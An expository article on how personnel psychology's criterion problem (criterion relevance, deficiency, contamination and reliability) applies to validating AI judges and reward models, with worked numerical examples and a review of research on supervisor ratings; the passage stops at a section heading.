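# The criterion problem from personnel psychology and the validation of AI judges

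## Hiring tests, AI judges and the measures used to check them

The criterion problem is the difficulty of finding a sound measure of job performance. Personnel psychologists validate a hiring test by comparing people's test scores with how well they later do the job. They call the measure of job performance the *criterion*, and they learned that a poor criterion can spoil the comparison however good the test is. Developers of artificial intelligence now face much the same difficulty with *AI judges*, models that score, rank or compare the outputs of AI systems. They check a judge by comparing its scores with users' votes, passed software tests, the quality of a model trained on the judge's scores, or sales. Few published studies of AI judges use the psychologists' vocabulary, but most of it applies.

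### What an AI judge does

Some judges are general-purpose language models that developers prompt to evaluate outputs. Others are *reward models*, which developers train to score outputs, using the scores to select outputs or train other models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) follows an earlier survey in describing a judge as a function. The function takes the material to evaluate, the qualities to look for, a format (one item at a time, two side by side, or a list) and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a score, a ranking or a label, perhaps with an explanation or suggestions for improvement.

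An AI judge's prompt can be very short. One sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for step-by-step reasoning and then a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Another presents two answers and asks for a verdict of A, B or tie. Judges in commercial settings often return more. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026), the judge of a customer-support agent receives the agent's instructions, the company's policies, the conversation and a log of the agent's tool calls. It returns a verdict on whether the agent completed the task, a yes or no on whether the agent made up any actions, and five ratings from 1 to 5. A fixed rule then turns these into a pass or a fail.

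Developers use such scores in three main ways. They rank systems by averaging a judge's scores over many prompts and comparing the averages. They select outputs through *best-of-n selection*, in which a model generates n answers to one prompt and the developer keeps the one the judge scores highest. They also use the scores as a training signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way of doing this. The judge marks each item of a rubric true or false for a given answer, and the reward is the total weight of the satisfied items divided by the total of all positive weights. If three items have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that satisfies the first and last earns 7/10. The training algorithm compares the rewards of several answers to the same question and makes the model more likely to produce the higher-reward ones.

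An AI judge may work well for one use and fail at another. Random errors in its scores tend to average out when a developer ranks whole systems over thousands of prompts, but not when the judge has to pick one of four answers to a single prompt. For this reason, Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, objects to the habit of checking judges with one overall correlation.

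### Why judges are seldom checked against correct answers

The obvious way to check an AI judge is to compare each of its verdicts with the correct one, and sometimes a developer can do this. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), an expert auditor labelled 522 support cases on three yes-or-no questions about the summary notes: whether they covered the customer's issue, whether they captured what the agent had promised, and whether they were true to the conversation. A careful reader can answer all three from the transcript.

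Many of the questions developers ask judges have no single right answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that raters may reasonably disagree about whether a long answer is helpful, or about whether a remark is toxic when that depends on the cultural context. Developers usually merge several human ratings into a single "gold label" and count how often the judge agrees with it. In an experiment on toxicity ratings with five commercial models as judges, Guerdan and colleagues found that the judge they selected this way performed 34% worse than the one they selected by taking the ambiguity into account.

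*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that automated evaluation for a customer-triage system agreed with human ratings in 76–92% of cases on objective qualities, but in only about 60% on subjective ones such as empathy and frustration. It is hard to say whether the judge or the human raters caused the drop, because nobody has a correct label for empathy.

So developers turn to a *downstream measure*, an outcome that they observe after the judge's scoring or separately from it. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) write in *LLJ Cards* that a project with an AI judge usually ends by measuring the correlation between the judge's scores and a reference metric that the developer chooses. They add that this covers only one aspect of validity. The criterion problem lies in the developer's choice of reference metric.

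### How psychologists validate a hiring test

In the standard design, an employer gives a test to applicants, waits until those it hires have worked for a while, measures their job performance, and correlates their test scores with their performance. The test score is the *predictor*, the measure of performance is the criterion, and the correlation between them is the *validity coefficient*. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship.

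The National Research Council (1991), in *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures*, a chapter of its study of job performance in the American military, gives an invented example with 400 people:

| Job performance | Low test score | Middle test score | High test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | 2 | 16 | 15 |
| Above average | 11 | 24 | 30 |
| Adequate | 40 | 144 | 53 |
| Unacceptable | 47 | 16 | 2 |
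| Total | 100 | 200 | 100 |

Nearly half of the low scorers turn out to be unacceptable, compared with 2 in 100 of the high scorers. Scoring the test from 1 to 3 and performance from 1 to 4 gives a validity coefficient of .40, which would not be unusual in practice. Schmidt and Hunter (1998) call the ability to predict future performance the most important property of a selection method, because its economic value to the employer rises in direct proportion to the coefficient. All of this assumes that the rows of the table are right and the people in the top row really are the superior workers.

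The standard account of what a criterion should measure comes from the psychologist Robert Thorndike. In 1949, as quoted by the National Research Council, he used the term *ultimate criterion* for "the complete final goal" of a given kind of selection or training. It includes everything that finally counts as success. Researchers can describe it but never fully measure it, so every study relies on a substitute, the *actual criterion*. They check the test against the actual criterion, but they generally have no further measure against which to check the criterion itself. *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance* (Gottfredson, 1991) gives this as the reason the criterion problem is so vexing.

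*Criterion relevance* is the overlap between the actual and the ultimate criterion. *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* (National Research Council, 1991) describes the best-known workplace example, which comes from the Second World War. The Army Air Force validated its pilot tests against completion of flight training. To check the tests, it sent 1,311 applicants into training regardless of their scores. Everyone in the lowest of nine score bands failed, compared with 23.9% of those in the highest. The Navy then tried to measure success in combat by asking 2,872 experienced pilots in the Pacific which comrades they would gladly fly with and which they would not. None of the tests built to predict success in training predicted these nominations to any marked degree.

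The tests may still have been useful in war. The pilots in combat had already passed selection and training, which narrows the spread of scores and tends to lower a correlation. Nominations by comrades are also only a proxy for performance in combat. But success in training was no substitute for evidence about combat.

*Criterion deficiency* is the part of the ultimate criterion that the actual criterion leaves out. The National Research Council notes that military training grades are based largely on written tests, so they may omit the equipment handling that the job depends on.

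*Criterion contamination* is systematic variation in the actual criterion that is unrelated to the ultimate one. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), in *Criterion Theory and Development* (2018), gives the example of a supervisor who rates an employee's decisions after learning that the employee had a top score on a reasoning test. Knowing the score may raise the rating, in which case the test seems to predict performance partly because its score influenced the rating. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) applies the term to language models that predict depression scores from a diagnostic interview, where the criterion is a clinician's rating based on the same interview.

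Contamination by circumstances outside the control of whoever is being assessed is called *opportunity bias*. For example, a salesperson with a rich territory sells more than an equally good colleague with a poor one. Gottfredson mentions the general complaint that sales volume reflects working conditions as well as the worker.

*Reliability* is the share of a measure's variance that recurs when someone repeats the measurement, so random error lowers it. A supervisor's ratings have low reliability if they change with the day of the week, even if they are not consistently too high or too low.

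### A problem as old as the tests

Austin and Villanova (1992), in *The Criterion Problem*, reviewed work on these questions from 1917, when American psychologists began designing tests for army recruits, to 1992. Most, and possibly all, of the field's founders took up the problem at some point. In an early manual, *Procedures in employment psychology*, Bingham and Freyd (1926) described an investigation that its researchers abandoned "for lack of a sound criterion".

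In 1946 John Jenkins, who led the Navy's wartime research, remarked that the previous decades had produced hundreds of articles on building predictors and almost nothing on what they were supposed to predict. Thousands of articles on criteria followed after 1950, but in 1991 the National Research Council found that the supervisor's rating was still the most common criterion outside the military. Such ratings are cheap and easy to obtain, but suspect because they depend on human judgement. Austin and Villanova describe mainly a change of attitude, in which psychologists moved away from prediction for its own sake and began to call for the criteria themselves to be validated.

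### The terms applied to a customer-support assistant

Suppose a company's AI assistant answers customers' questions, and an AI judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. To check the scores, the company compares them with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that customers leave at the end of a chat.

The ultimate criterion is that the customer's problem is solved and stays solved. The actual criterion is a thumbs-up. The judge's score is the predictor, and its correlation with the votes, counted as 1 for up and 0 for down, is the validity coefficient. The judge therefore corresponds to the hiring test, and the answers correspond to the applicants. These roles are easy to confuse because a judge closely resembles a supervisor.

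The vote has some relevance, because customers whose problem has gone away are presumably more likely to press the thumbs-up. It is deficient because it comes too early. A customer votes as soon as the router works again, and the router may fail the next morning. Real systems have the same gap. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) includes a checklist for a language model that evaluates contact-centre agents, and its conditions for a resolved problem cover only the call itself. They are a resolution or full clarification by the end of the call and the customer's acknowledgement, for which "okay" or "thanks" is enough.

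Customer votes are contaminated when they reflect something other than how well the assistant solved the problem. Some customers will reward a friendly tone, and others will vote the assistant down because of last month's price rise. If the company runs two assistants and sends password resets to one and billing disputes to the other, the first will probably get more thumbs-up even if its answers are no better. This is called opportunity bias. If the judge also gives friendly answers higher scores, friendliness will raise the correlation between scores and votes without making either a better measure of whether the problem was solved.

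The company could wait a month and count the customers who came back with the same complaint. This criterion would be more relevant but still deficient, because it would miss the customers who gave up and went to a competitor. Bechtoldt (1951) observed that when selection proceeds in stages, the criterion at one stage can serve as a predictor for the next. In the same way, the company could treat the thumbs-up votes as a predictor and check them against the new criterion, repeat complaints.

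Writers on AI judges mostly use "criterion" to mean an item on the judge's rubric, such as politeness or accuracy. In the personnel psychologists' sense, a criterion is a separate measure used to check the judge. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this sense when it describes criterion validity as correlation with "a known validated standard". A thumbs-up hardly qualifies as such a standard, because usually nobody has validated it.

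### When the judge takes the supervisor's place

When a developer validates an AI judge, the judge is the predictor. If its scores are later used as the criterion for validating something else, they have the same role as a supervisor's ratings in personnel psychology. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a judge this way. To test whether its instrument's scores predict how models behave, the study used human ratings of 300 samples as the primary criterion and an AI judge's ratings of all samples as a secondary one. The judge's ratings were secondary because judges may share biases with the models they rate, a concern that personnel psychologists would describe as criterion contamination.

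This reference treats AI judges as predictors. But researchers now routinely use one model's scores to check another's, and the checking model's scores then serve as the criterion, as a supervisor's ratings do for a hiring test. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), four people and two strong language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, checked the AI judges. The study reports the judges' agreement with each group separately, so readers can at least see where the human and model criteria differ.

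Zhang and colleagues took the majority vote of three stronger models as the correct label. One of the three, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the models trained with each judge. It therefore supplied part of the criterion for the judges' accuracy and all of the criterion for their usefulness in training. One of the judges being tested was GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family. Any bias the two models share would contaminate both criteria in the smaller model's favour.

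## How a flawed criterion changes a validity coefficient

Some flaws in a criterion lower every judge's validity coefficient by the same proportion, so the best judge still has the highest coefficient. Others raise one judge's coefficient and lower another's, so a developer who relies on the coefficients picks the wrong judge. Simple algebra is enough to distinguish the two kinds of flaw.

### Random error

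Suppose users rate an assistant's answers, and each rating depends partly on chance, such as how closely the user happened to read. This random error makes the ratings more spread out but is unrelated to the AI judge's scores. A correlation is the covariance of two measures (how far they rise and fall together) divided by the product of their standard deviations (how spread out each one is). The error increases the ratings' standard deviation and leaves the covariance unchanged, so the correlation between the ratings and the judge's scores falls.

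The judge's scores can contain random error too, for example if it gives the same answer a 7 in one run and an 8 in the next. The combined effect is:

observed validity = true validity × √(reliability of the judge × reliability of the criterion)

True validity here means the correlation between the judge and the criterion if neither had random error. If the true validity is .50, and the reliabilities are .80 for the judge and .52 for the criterion, the observed validity is .50 × √(.80 × .52), or about .32.

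Psychologists often use this formula in reverse. They usually correct only for error in the criterion, because an employer has to use the test with whatever errors it contains. To do this, they divide the observed validity by the square root of the criterion's reliability. In *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings*, Shen, Cucina and colleagues (2014) defend a reliability of .52 for one supervisor's ratings. This estimate comes from pooled studies, and other psychologists dispute it. The square root of .52 is .72, so an observed validity of .30 becomes .30/.72, or about .42.

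The figure of .72 is also the highest correlation that even a perfect predictor of true performance could have with one supervisor's ratings, because 48% of the variance in those ratings is error. For a colleague's ratings, which are less reliable, this ceiling is .65. Averaging ratings from several supervisors raises the ceiling. Shen and colleagues calculated that reliability rises from .52 with one supervisor to .68 with two and .76 with three, and at .76 the ceiling is .87.

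Dividing by .72 multiplies the validity of every predictor checked against the same ratings by 1.39, so the correction cannot change the order of the predictors or which ones an employer would prefer. Shen and colleagues show this with 19 predictors of job performance. Before correction, work samples have a validity of .39, tests of general mental ability .37 and handwriting analysis .01. Correcting with a reliability of .52 gives .54, .51 and .02, and correcting with a reliability of .80 gives .44, .41 and .02.

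The same holds for AI judges, as long as developers check them against the same criterion. But suppose one developer checks a judge with a true validity of .50 against single user ratings with a reliability of .52, and finds a coefficient of .36. Another developer checks a judge with a true validity of .45 against averages of three ratings, with a reliability of .76, and finds .39. The worse judge now has the higher coefficient, only because its developer averaged more ratings.

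Random error also makes it harder to tell judges apart in a small sample. When the criterion has a reliability of .52, true validities of .50 and .40 shrink to .36 and .29, and the developer needs at least about twice as many answers to detect the smaller gap.

### Brogden and Taylor's classification

Unlike random error, a bias in the criterion does not average out over enough ratings. Brogden and Taylor (1950) remarked in *The theory and classification of criterion bias* that insisting on validation was practically a trademark of professional psychologists, yet few of them had thought systematically about how to construct a criterion. SIOP lists four kinds of bias adapted from their paper, including criterion deficiency and criterion contamination. A third, *scale-unit bias*, means that the steps on the criterion's scale are unequal, as when the difference between one star and two stands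 for much more than that between four and five. The fourth, *criterion distortion*, means that someone has combined the elements of the criterion with the wrong weights, for example by counting speed as heavily as accuracy in a job where speed hardly matters.

Contamination can be fairly harmless or very harmful, depending on the predictor. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), citing Brogden and Taylor, explains that it is most serious when the irrelevant factor correlates with the predictor. For instance, grades in military training may depend more on verbal ability than the job does. A written aptitude test also depends on verbal ability, so it may well predict the grades better than it predicts job performance.

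A worker's personal appearance can also contaminate ratings of a hands-on task. If good-looking recruits score no higher than others on a written test, this contamination will only lower the test's validity coefficient, much as random error does.

### A contaminated criterion: answer length

Suppose that only the accuracy of an answer, A, ultimately matters. The developer checks judges against user votes, which depend equally on A and on the answer's length, L. Length is known to influence real votes. For simplicity, A and L are independent, and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

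ultimate criterion = A

actual criterion = (A + L)/√2

Dividing by √2 gives the actual criterion a standard deviation of 1 as well. The developer has two judges to choose from:

judge 1 = 0.6A + noise

judge 2 = 0.4A + 0.7L + noise

The noise is random and scaled so that each judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1. From here on, a judge's true validity means the correlation between its scores, including the noise, and the ultimate criterion.

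On this scale, the correlation between two measures is the product of their weights on A plus the product of their weights on L. The actual criterion has a weight of 1/√2, or about .71, on each. Its correlation with judge 1 is therefore 0.6 × .71, or .42, and its correlation with judge 2 is 0.4 × .71 plus 0.7 × .71, or .78.

| | True validity | Observed validity |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 (accuracy only) | .60 | .42 |
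| Judge 2 (accuracy and length) | .40 | .78 |

Judge 1 is the better judge of accuracy, but the developer will pick judge 2.

The order of these two judges would reverse even with much milder contamination, once length accounts for more than about 8% of the variance in the votes. If length accounts for half the variance, as it does here, judge 2 overtakes judge 1 once its weight on length is slightly more than 0.2.

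Suppose the developer uses judge 2 for best-of-n selection with four answers per prompt. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of four is on average about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. The answers judge 2 selects will be .41 standard deviations more accurate than a random answer and .72 standard deviations longer. With judge 1, the gain in accuracy would have been .62. But if the developer checks the selected answers with the same kind of vote, the check will repeat the mistake and judge 2 will again look better, with a gain of .80 against .44 for judge 1.

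The votes would also mislead a developer trying to improve the judge. Suppose the developer changes judge 1 so that it marks long answers down, and its scores become 0.6A − 0.3L + noise. It still judges accuracy as well as before, with a true validity of .60, but its observed validity drops from .42 to .21, so the developer would probably throw the new version away.

It matters a lot that judge 2 and the votes both depend on length. If something neither judge can detect, such as the user's mood, influenced the votes in place of length, the votes would still be half irrelevant, but the observed validities would be .42 for judge 1 and .28 for judge 2. Both would have fallen by the same proportion, and the better judge would come first.

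### A deficient criterion: whether the fix lasts

Suppose the company with the customer-support assistant cares equally about whether an answer is accurate and whether the fix lasts (durability, D), and that these are again independent. The company checks its judges against an expert's same-day assessment, which covers only accuracy.

ultimate criterion = (A + D)/√2

actual criterion = A

Judge 1 is the same as before. The company compares it with a judge that is poor at spotting inaccurate advice but fairly good at recognising fixes that last:

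judge 3 = 0.3A + 0.6D + noise

| | True validity | Observed validity |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 (accuracy only) | .42 | .60 |
| Judge 3 (accuracy and durability) | .64 | .30 |

Judge 3 is half as good as judge 1 by the company's measure, but 50% better by the standard the company really cares about. The expert's assessment omits most of what judge 3 gets right, so those correct judgments look like noise in the company's figures.

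Judge 1's observed validity is also too high. Apart from chance variation in the sample, random error can only lower a coefficient. A deficient criterion can raise it, because a judge that does well on the part of the job the criterion covers isn't penalized for doing badly on the rest.

The harm from leaving out durability depends on how the judges differ. If none of them could tell whether a fix would last, the omission would exaggerate all their validities by the same proportion, and the company would still pick the best judge. The omission would also matter less if accurate advice usually produced lasting fixes. If accuracy and durability correlated .80, accuracy alone would correlate about .95 with the ultimate criterion, compared with .71 if the two were independent.

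Even a correlation of .95 between the actual criterion and the ultimate one leaves room for error. If a judge's observed validity is .60, its true validity can then lie anywhere from .32 to .82. If the two criteria correlate only .71, as in both of these examples, the range runs from −.14 to .99. (The limits are rR ± √((1 − r²)(1 − R²)), where r is the observed validity and R is the correlation between the two criteria.) The extremes are unlikely, but the observed validity alone does not rule them out. The company also cannot calculate R, because nobody can fully measure the ultimate criterion.

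In 1971 Lee Cronbach, an authority on educational and psychological testing, warned about deficiency or contamination in a criterion that would enhance "the apparent validity of one predictor while lowering the apparent validity of another", in a passage that the National Research Council quotes. Both examples fit his description. Adding length to the criterion raised judge 2's validity coefficient from .40 to .78 and lowered judge 1's from .60 to .42. Leaving out durability raised judge 1's from .42 to .60 and lowered judge 3's from .64 to .30.

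### Wrong weights and unequal steps

A company can include both accuracy and durability in its criterion and still weight them badly. If it weights them equally, judge 3 ranks above judge 1, which is correct in this example. If it gives accuracy more than twice the weight of durability, the order reverses. Deficiency is the extreme case, in which something that matters has a weight of zero.

Real data show how much the weights can matter. The National Research Council describes a hands-on test of job performance for Marine Corps riflemen in which twelve basic infantry tasks made up 60% of the total score, firing a rifle with live ammunition 25% and more advanced tasks 15%. The Marines' General Technical aptitude score, which the services used to assign recruits to infantry jobs, correlated .51 with land navigation, .13 with live firing and .02 with hand grenades. The aptitude score could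 therefore have looked nearly useless or rather good, depending on whether the person choosing the weights thought a rifleman's job was mostly shooting or valued navigation.

Random error does not explain most of the difference between .51 and .13. The reliabilities were .73 for land navigation and .45 for live firing, and correcting for unreliability raises the correlations to about .60 and .19. The aptitude score was much more closely related to land navigation than to live firing, so any choice of weights for the two tasks was also a judgement about what makes a good rifleman.

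The damage from unequal steps on a scale is harder to notice. Suppose answers fall into four equally common grades (useless, fair, good and excellent), each worth one point more than the one below. One judge can only tell the useless answers from the rest, and another can only tell the excellent answers from the rest. Each judge's scores correlate .77 with the true value of the answers.

Now suppose users give these four grades average ratings of 1, 4, 4.5 and 5 stars. Against these ratings, the judge that catches useless answers has a validity of .97, and the judge that picks out excellent ones has a validity of .51. The validities differ because the ratings put useless and fair three stars apart, but neighboring grades above fair only half a star apart. This happens even though the ratings leave out nothing relevant and include nothing irrelevant.

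A rank correlation uses only the order of the ratings, and here it gives .77 for both judges. But it treats the steps between these grades as equal, which would be wrong if a useless answer did far more harm than a fair one. The developer still has to decide how much worse each grade is than the one above it.

### Why a more reliable criterion does not help

Correcting for unreliability doesn't fix the validity coefficient in either the length example or the durability example. An answer will have the same length next week, and an expert who ignores durability today will presumably ignore it tomorrow. As described above, both actual criteria repeat perfectly, so their reliability is 1. The correction divides the validity coefficient by the square root of the reliability, which here leaves it unchanged.

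Suppose the votes also contain random error, so that their reliability is .52. The observed validities in the length example fall from .42 to .31 for judge 1 and from .78 to .56 for judge 2. The correction restores .42 and .78, which still puts the judges in the wrong order. In the durability example, the same amount of random error would lower judge 1's observed validity from .60 to .43, which happens to be close to its true validity of .42. The correction would then make the estimate worse by moving it back to .60.

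Collecting more votes has the same limits as the correction, because averaging removes only chance differences between votes. If most users prefer longer answers, the average of a thousand votes will still include that preference, and the developer will have a very precise measure of something they didn't intend to measure.

Contamination can even make a criterion look more reliable. Suppose each vote is the sum of accuracy, length and the individual user's random error, with variances of 1, 1 and 2. Two users' votes on the same answer then correlate (1 + 1)/4, or .50. If the developer could persuade users to ignore length, the correlation would fall to 1/3, or .33, even though the votes would measure accuracy better. A developer who chose the set of votes with the higher agreement would therefore choose the contaminated set.

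### Suspicious coefficients and possible repairs

A validity coefficient that seems too high may indicate a flawed criterion. In *When High Validity May Indicate a Faulty Criterion*, Gulliksen (1976) complained that test developers usually accept the available criterion as final and revise their tests to agree with it. He reported numerous cases in which a test had low validity when its content and earlier data suggested it should be high, or the reverse. Changing the criterion had often reversed the results in the expected direction. He urged developers to evaluate their criteria, especially when some coefficients seem too low, too high or too variable.

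The length example shows how a coefficient can be too high. A judge that responded only to accuracy could not have a validity above .71 there, because accuracy itself correlates only .71 with the votes. Judge 2 has a validity of .78, so it must also respond to something else that is related to the votes. In practice, a developer will rarely know the limit so exactly. But when a cheap judge predicts users' votes better than a careful expert does, the developer has reason to check whether something other than quality influences both the judge and the users.

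If the developer suspects that length is influencing the votes, it can at least measure length. In the example, subtracting the effect of length from the votes leaves accuracy, so the judges' correlations with the corrected votes are the true ones, .60 and .40. The developer should correct only the votes, not the judges' scores. If it instead compares only answers of equal length, judge 2's validity comes out at about .56, nearly as high as judge 1's, because the comparison hides judge 2's tendency to give long answers high scores. That tendency would affect its scores again when answers differed in length.

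This repair works fully only because length and accuracy are independent in the example. If longer answers are more accurate, subtracting the effect of length also removes some of the accuracy, and the criterion becomes deficient. The developer then needs other evidence about how much of the length effect reflects accuracy.

No such adjustment can be made for durability. If nobody recorded whether the fixes lasted, no calculation can recover that from the existing data, and the company has to ask its customers. It could start with a few hundred follow-up calls, which might be enough to show that judge 3 detects something the expert's assessment leaves out.

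Messick (1987) argued in *Validity* that construct validity is the only type of validity, and that supporting it takes several lines of evidence. A correlation with one criterion is one such line. In the length example, it would have helped to correlate each judge's scores with length. The correlations would have been 0 for judge 1 and .70 for judge 2, and the developer could have computed them without collecting any votes.

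Random error in a shared criterion is mostly a nuisance for a developer choosing between judges, because it lowers every judge's validity coefficient by the same proportion and more data can make up for it. Contamination unrelated to any judge's scores also lowers every coefficient by the same proportion, but more data will not remove it, so the coefficients stay too low. The developer may choose the wrong judge when the judges respond differently to whatever the criterion adds, omits or weights wrongly, or when they are good at different parts of an uneven scale. Developers often compare judges because they work differently, so this is likely to be common.

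## What personnel research found about supervisor ratings and their alternatives

Supervisors' ratings are the most common criterion in personnel research, so psychologists have studied extensively what those ratings contain. They have compared two supervisors' ratings of the same employee and checked ratings against tests in which soldiers fired a rifle or found their way across country. The results show how large the flaws in a real criterion can be.

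### How closely two supervisors agree

Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, pooled studies in which more than one supervisor rated the same employees. Across 40 samples with 14,650 employees, two supervisors' overall ratings correlated .52 on average. Shen and colleagues defend this figure as the reliability of such ratings and list five other estimates, which range from .45 to .60.

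In every comparison that Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt made, supervisors agreed with their own ratings more than with each other's. A supervisor's opinion of an employee is therefore fairly stable, but part of it is peculiar to that supervisor. An employer who estimates reliability by asking the same supervisor twice will overestimate it.

A newer estimate, from *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), is higher. The paper covers 132 independent samples and uses a method that keeps a few very large studies from dominating the average. It puts agreement between supervisors at .65 overall, .57 for managers and .68 for other employees, and advises against using one average for all jobs because of this difference.

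The choice of reliability figure can change the order of the corrected validities as well as their size. Suppose one test has an observed validity of .30 among managers and another has .31 among clerks. If a psychologist corrects both with the same reliability, the second test stays ahead. If the psychologist uses .57 for the managers and .68 for the clerks, the corrected validities are .40 for the first test and .38 for the second. The order can change because the two tests do not share a criterion.

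High agreement between supervisors also doesn't prove that their ratings are accurate. Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Selection tests work better than we think they do, and have for years* that supervisors who share a bias against some group will agree more because of it.

### How much of a rating belongs to the rater

*Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) used two large data sets to divide the variance in ratings among its sources. Each manager received ratings on three aspects of performance from two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. With that many raters, researchers can separate what they all see in a manager from what only one of them sees. If one peer gives a manager high marks on everything and the other raters don't, the analysis attributes the high marks to that peer.

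| Source of variance in the ratings | First data set (2,350 managers) | Second data set (2,142 managers) |
|---|---|---|
| The individual rater's tendencies | 62% | 53% |
| The manager's performance | 21% | 25% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

The rater's position had a small effect on ratings from bosses and subordinates and none on ratings from peers. In both data sets, ratings depended more than twice as much on who gave them as on the performance of the person being rated.

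These percentages are hard to reconcile with a correlation of .52. If performance accounts for about a quarter of the variance, two supervisors' ratings should correlate only about .25, plus whatever the supervisors share because of their role. But the two studies measured slightly different things. The .52 is for supervisors' overall ratings, while Scullen and colleagues averaged over several kinds of rater and used ratings meant to help managers develop. Foster and colleagues cite later work that attributes 20–30% of the variance to the person rated, depending on how researchers combine the ratings, so neither a quarter nor a half holds for ratings in general.

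### Liking, expectations and ethnic group

A rater's tendencies could be harmless to a validation study if they were unrelated to the test. To investigate this, Lefkowitz and Battista (1995), in *Potential Sources of Criterion Bias in Supervisor Ratings Used for Test Validation*, used ratings from an actual validation study to examine four possible sources of contamination: how much supervisors liked their subordinates, what they expected of the subordinates' qualifications, ethnic group and sex.

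Lefkowitz and Battista found that supervisors' liking for employees was very strongly associated with their ratings, even after allowing for the employees' ability. Supervisors' expectations correlated with the ratings they gave after one month but not after five. Ethnic group made no difference at one month, but by five months supervisors were giving higher ratings to subordinates of their own group. The study found no evidence of bias by sex. The National Research Council cites an earlier review that also found that raters tend to give higher ratings to members of their own race, though the degree of integration in the workplace may affect this.

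When Lefkowitz and Battista controlled for these influences statistically, their estimates of the test's validity fell substantially. Contamination unrelated to test scores lowers a test's apparent validity, so removing it should have raised the estimates. The fall suggests that at least some of the influences were related to the test scores and had made the test look more valid than it was.

Another possibility is that supervisors like employees because they work well, and that employees who do well on the test work better. Liking would then partly result from good performance, and statistically controlling for it would remove some real differences in performance along with the bias. Lefkowitz and Battista themselves ask whether such influences are relevant to the construct. Their data cover only the first five months of a job, and a correlation between liking and ratings cannot show which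 came first.

Psychologists have tried to keep such influences out by redesigning the forms. A behaviourally anchored rating scale, for example, describes the kind of performance that each value represents, which gives supervisors a more definite guide than labels like "good" or "poor". But according to Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, the accumulated research suggests that the format of the scale makes no substantial difference.

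### Different criteria favour different tests

Checking the same kinds of test against several criteria is the most direct way to see how the choice of criterion affects validity. *Metaanalyses of Validity Studies Published Between 1964 and 1982* (Schmitt, Gooding and colleagues, 1984) collected 366 validity coefficients from 99 articles in two leading journals. The average validity was .28. It was lowest for productivity (.21) and staff turnover (.25), and not much higher for performance ratings (about .26) and for grades and other measures of achievement (.27). It was clearly higher for promotions and other changes of status (.36), for wages (.38) and for work samples (.40), in which employees carry out a piece of the job under test conditions.

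Many psychologists had suspected that ratings inflate validity coefficients because they are subjective. Schmitt and colleagues concluded that they do not, since ratings generally gave lower coefficients than other criteria. This conclusion goes a little too far, because a rating can contain both a bias that raises a test's validity coefficient and enough random error to lower it by more, and the average coefficient shows only the net effect. Schmitt and colleagues themselves suggest that low reliability may explain the low coefficients.

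The comparison between types of test is more revealing:

| Predictor | Performance ratings | Achievement and grades | Status change | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General mental ability | .22 | .44 | .28 | – |
| Biographical data | .32 | .23 | .33 | .53 |
| Assessment centre | .43 | .31 | .41 | .24 |
| Personality | .21 | .15 | .13 | .27 |

An assessment centre puts candidates through a series of exercises while observers rate them. Assessment centres predict performance ratings about twice as well as tests of mental ability do, but the mental ability tests are better at predicting grades. Assessment centres predict wages less well than even personality questionnaires, which are the weakest predictors of each of the other criteria.

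Some of these averages come from small samples. The .43 for assessment centres comes from six coefficients and 394 people, and the .24 from four coefficients and 301 people. The jobs also differ, so the criterion may not explain every reversal. The .43 may be high partly because an assessment centre score is itself a rating, as Schmitt and colleagues observe, and the same rater habits may affect both that score and the ratings it predicts. An AI judge's score is a rating too, which is a reason for caution when it correlates most closely with human ratings.

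### Records of output have the same faults

A company that distrusts its supervisors' ratings can instead count sales, units produced or days of absence from its records. Someone still has to decide what to count, even though the counting itself requires no opinion. *The Use of Objective Measures as Criteria in I/O Psychology* (2012) describes contamination and deficiency as inherent in any single objective measure or small set of them, and recommends using such measures together with ratings in most cases.

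Viswesvaran and Ones cite an argument by Hunter and Hirsh that records suffer from contamination and deficiency more than judgements do. They think judgements by knowledgeable and motivated raters are likely to be more relevant. They do not explain why, but one possible reason is that performance includes more than assigned tasks. Employees also help colleagues, suggest improvements, waste time and occasionally steal, and there is evidence that supervisors take all of this into account.

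Hunt's model of entry-level work, which Viswesvaran and Ones summarise, shows how much a record such as a sales figure can miss. Hunt derived the model from ratings of more than 18,000 employees, mostly in shops. Its nine dimensions include thoroughness, willingness to change shifts, theft, and willingness to enforce rules when that may mean confronting a customer, such as checking for shoplifting. A sales figure covers almost none of this, and judging by sales might even favour a cashier who never confronts anybody. Sales also depend on the shop's location and the time of the shift, which a supervisor can at least try to allow for.

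This is a good reason to expect supervisors to notice more, but they may still not give better ratings. A supervisor who has seen an employee help a colleague may also like that employee, and both may affect the rating. The low average validity for productivity doesn't settle the matter either, because productivity may be a poor criterion or the tests may have been poor predictors of it. Of the 30 coefficients for productivity that Schmitt and colleagues collected, 19 came from biographical data.

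### The military's hands-on tests

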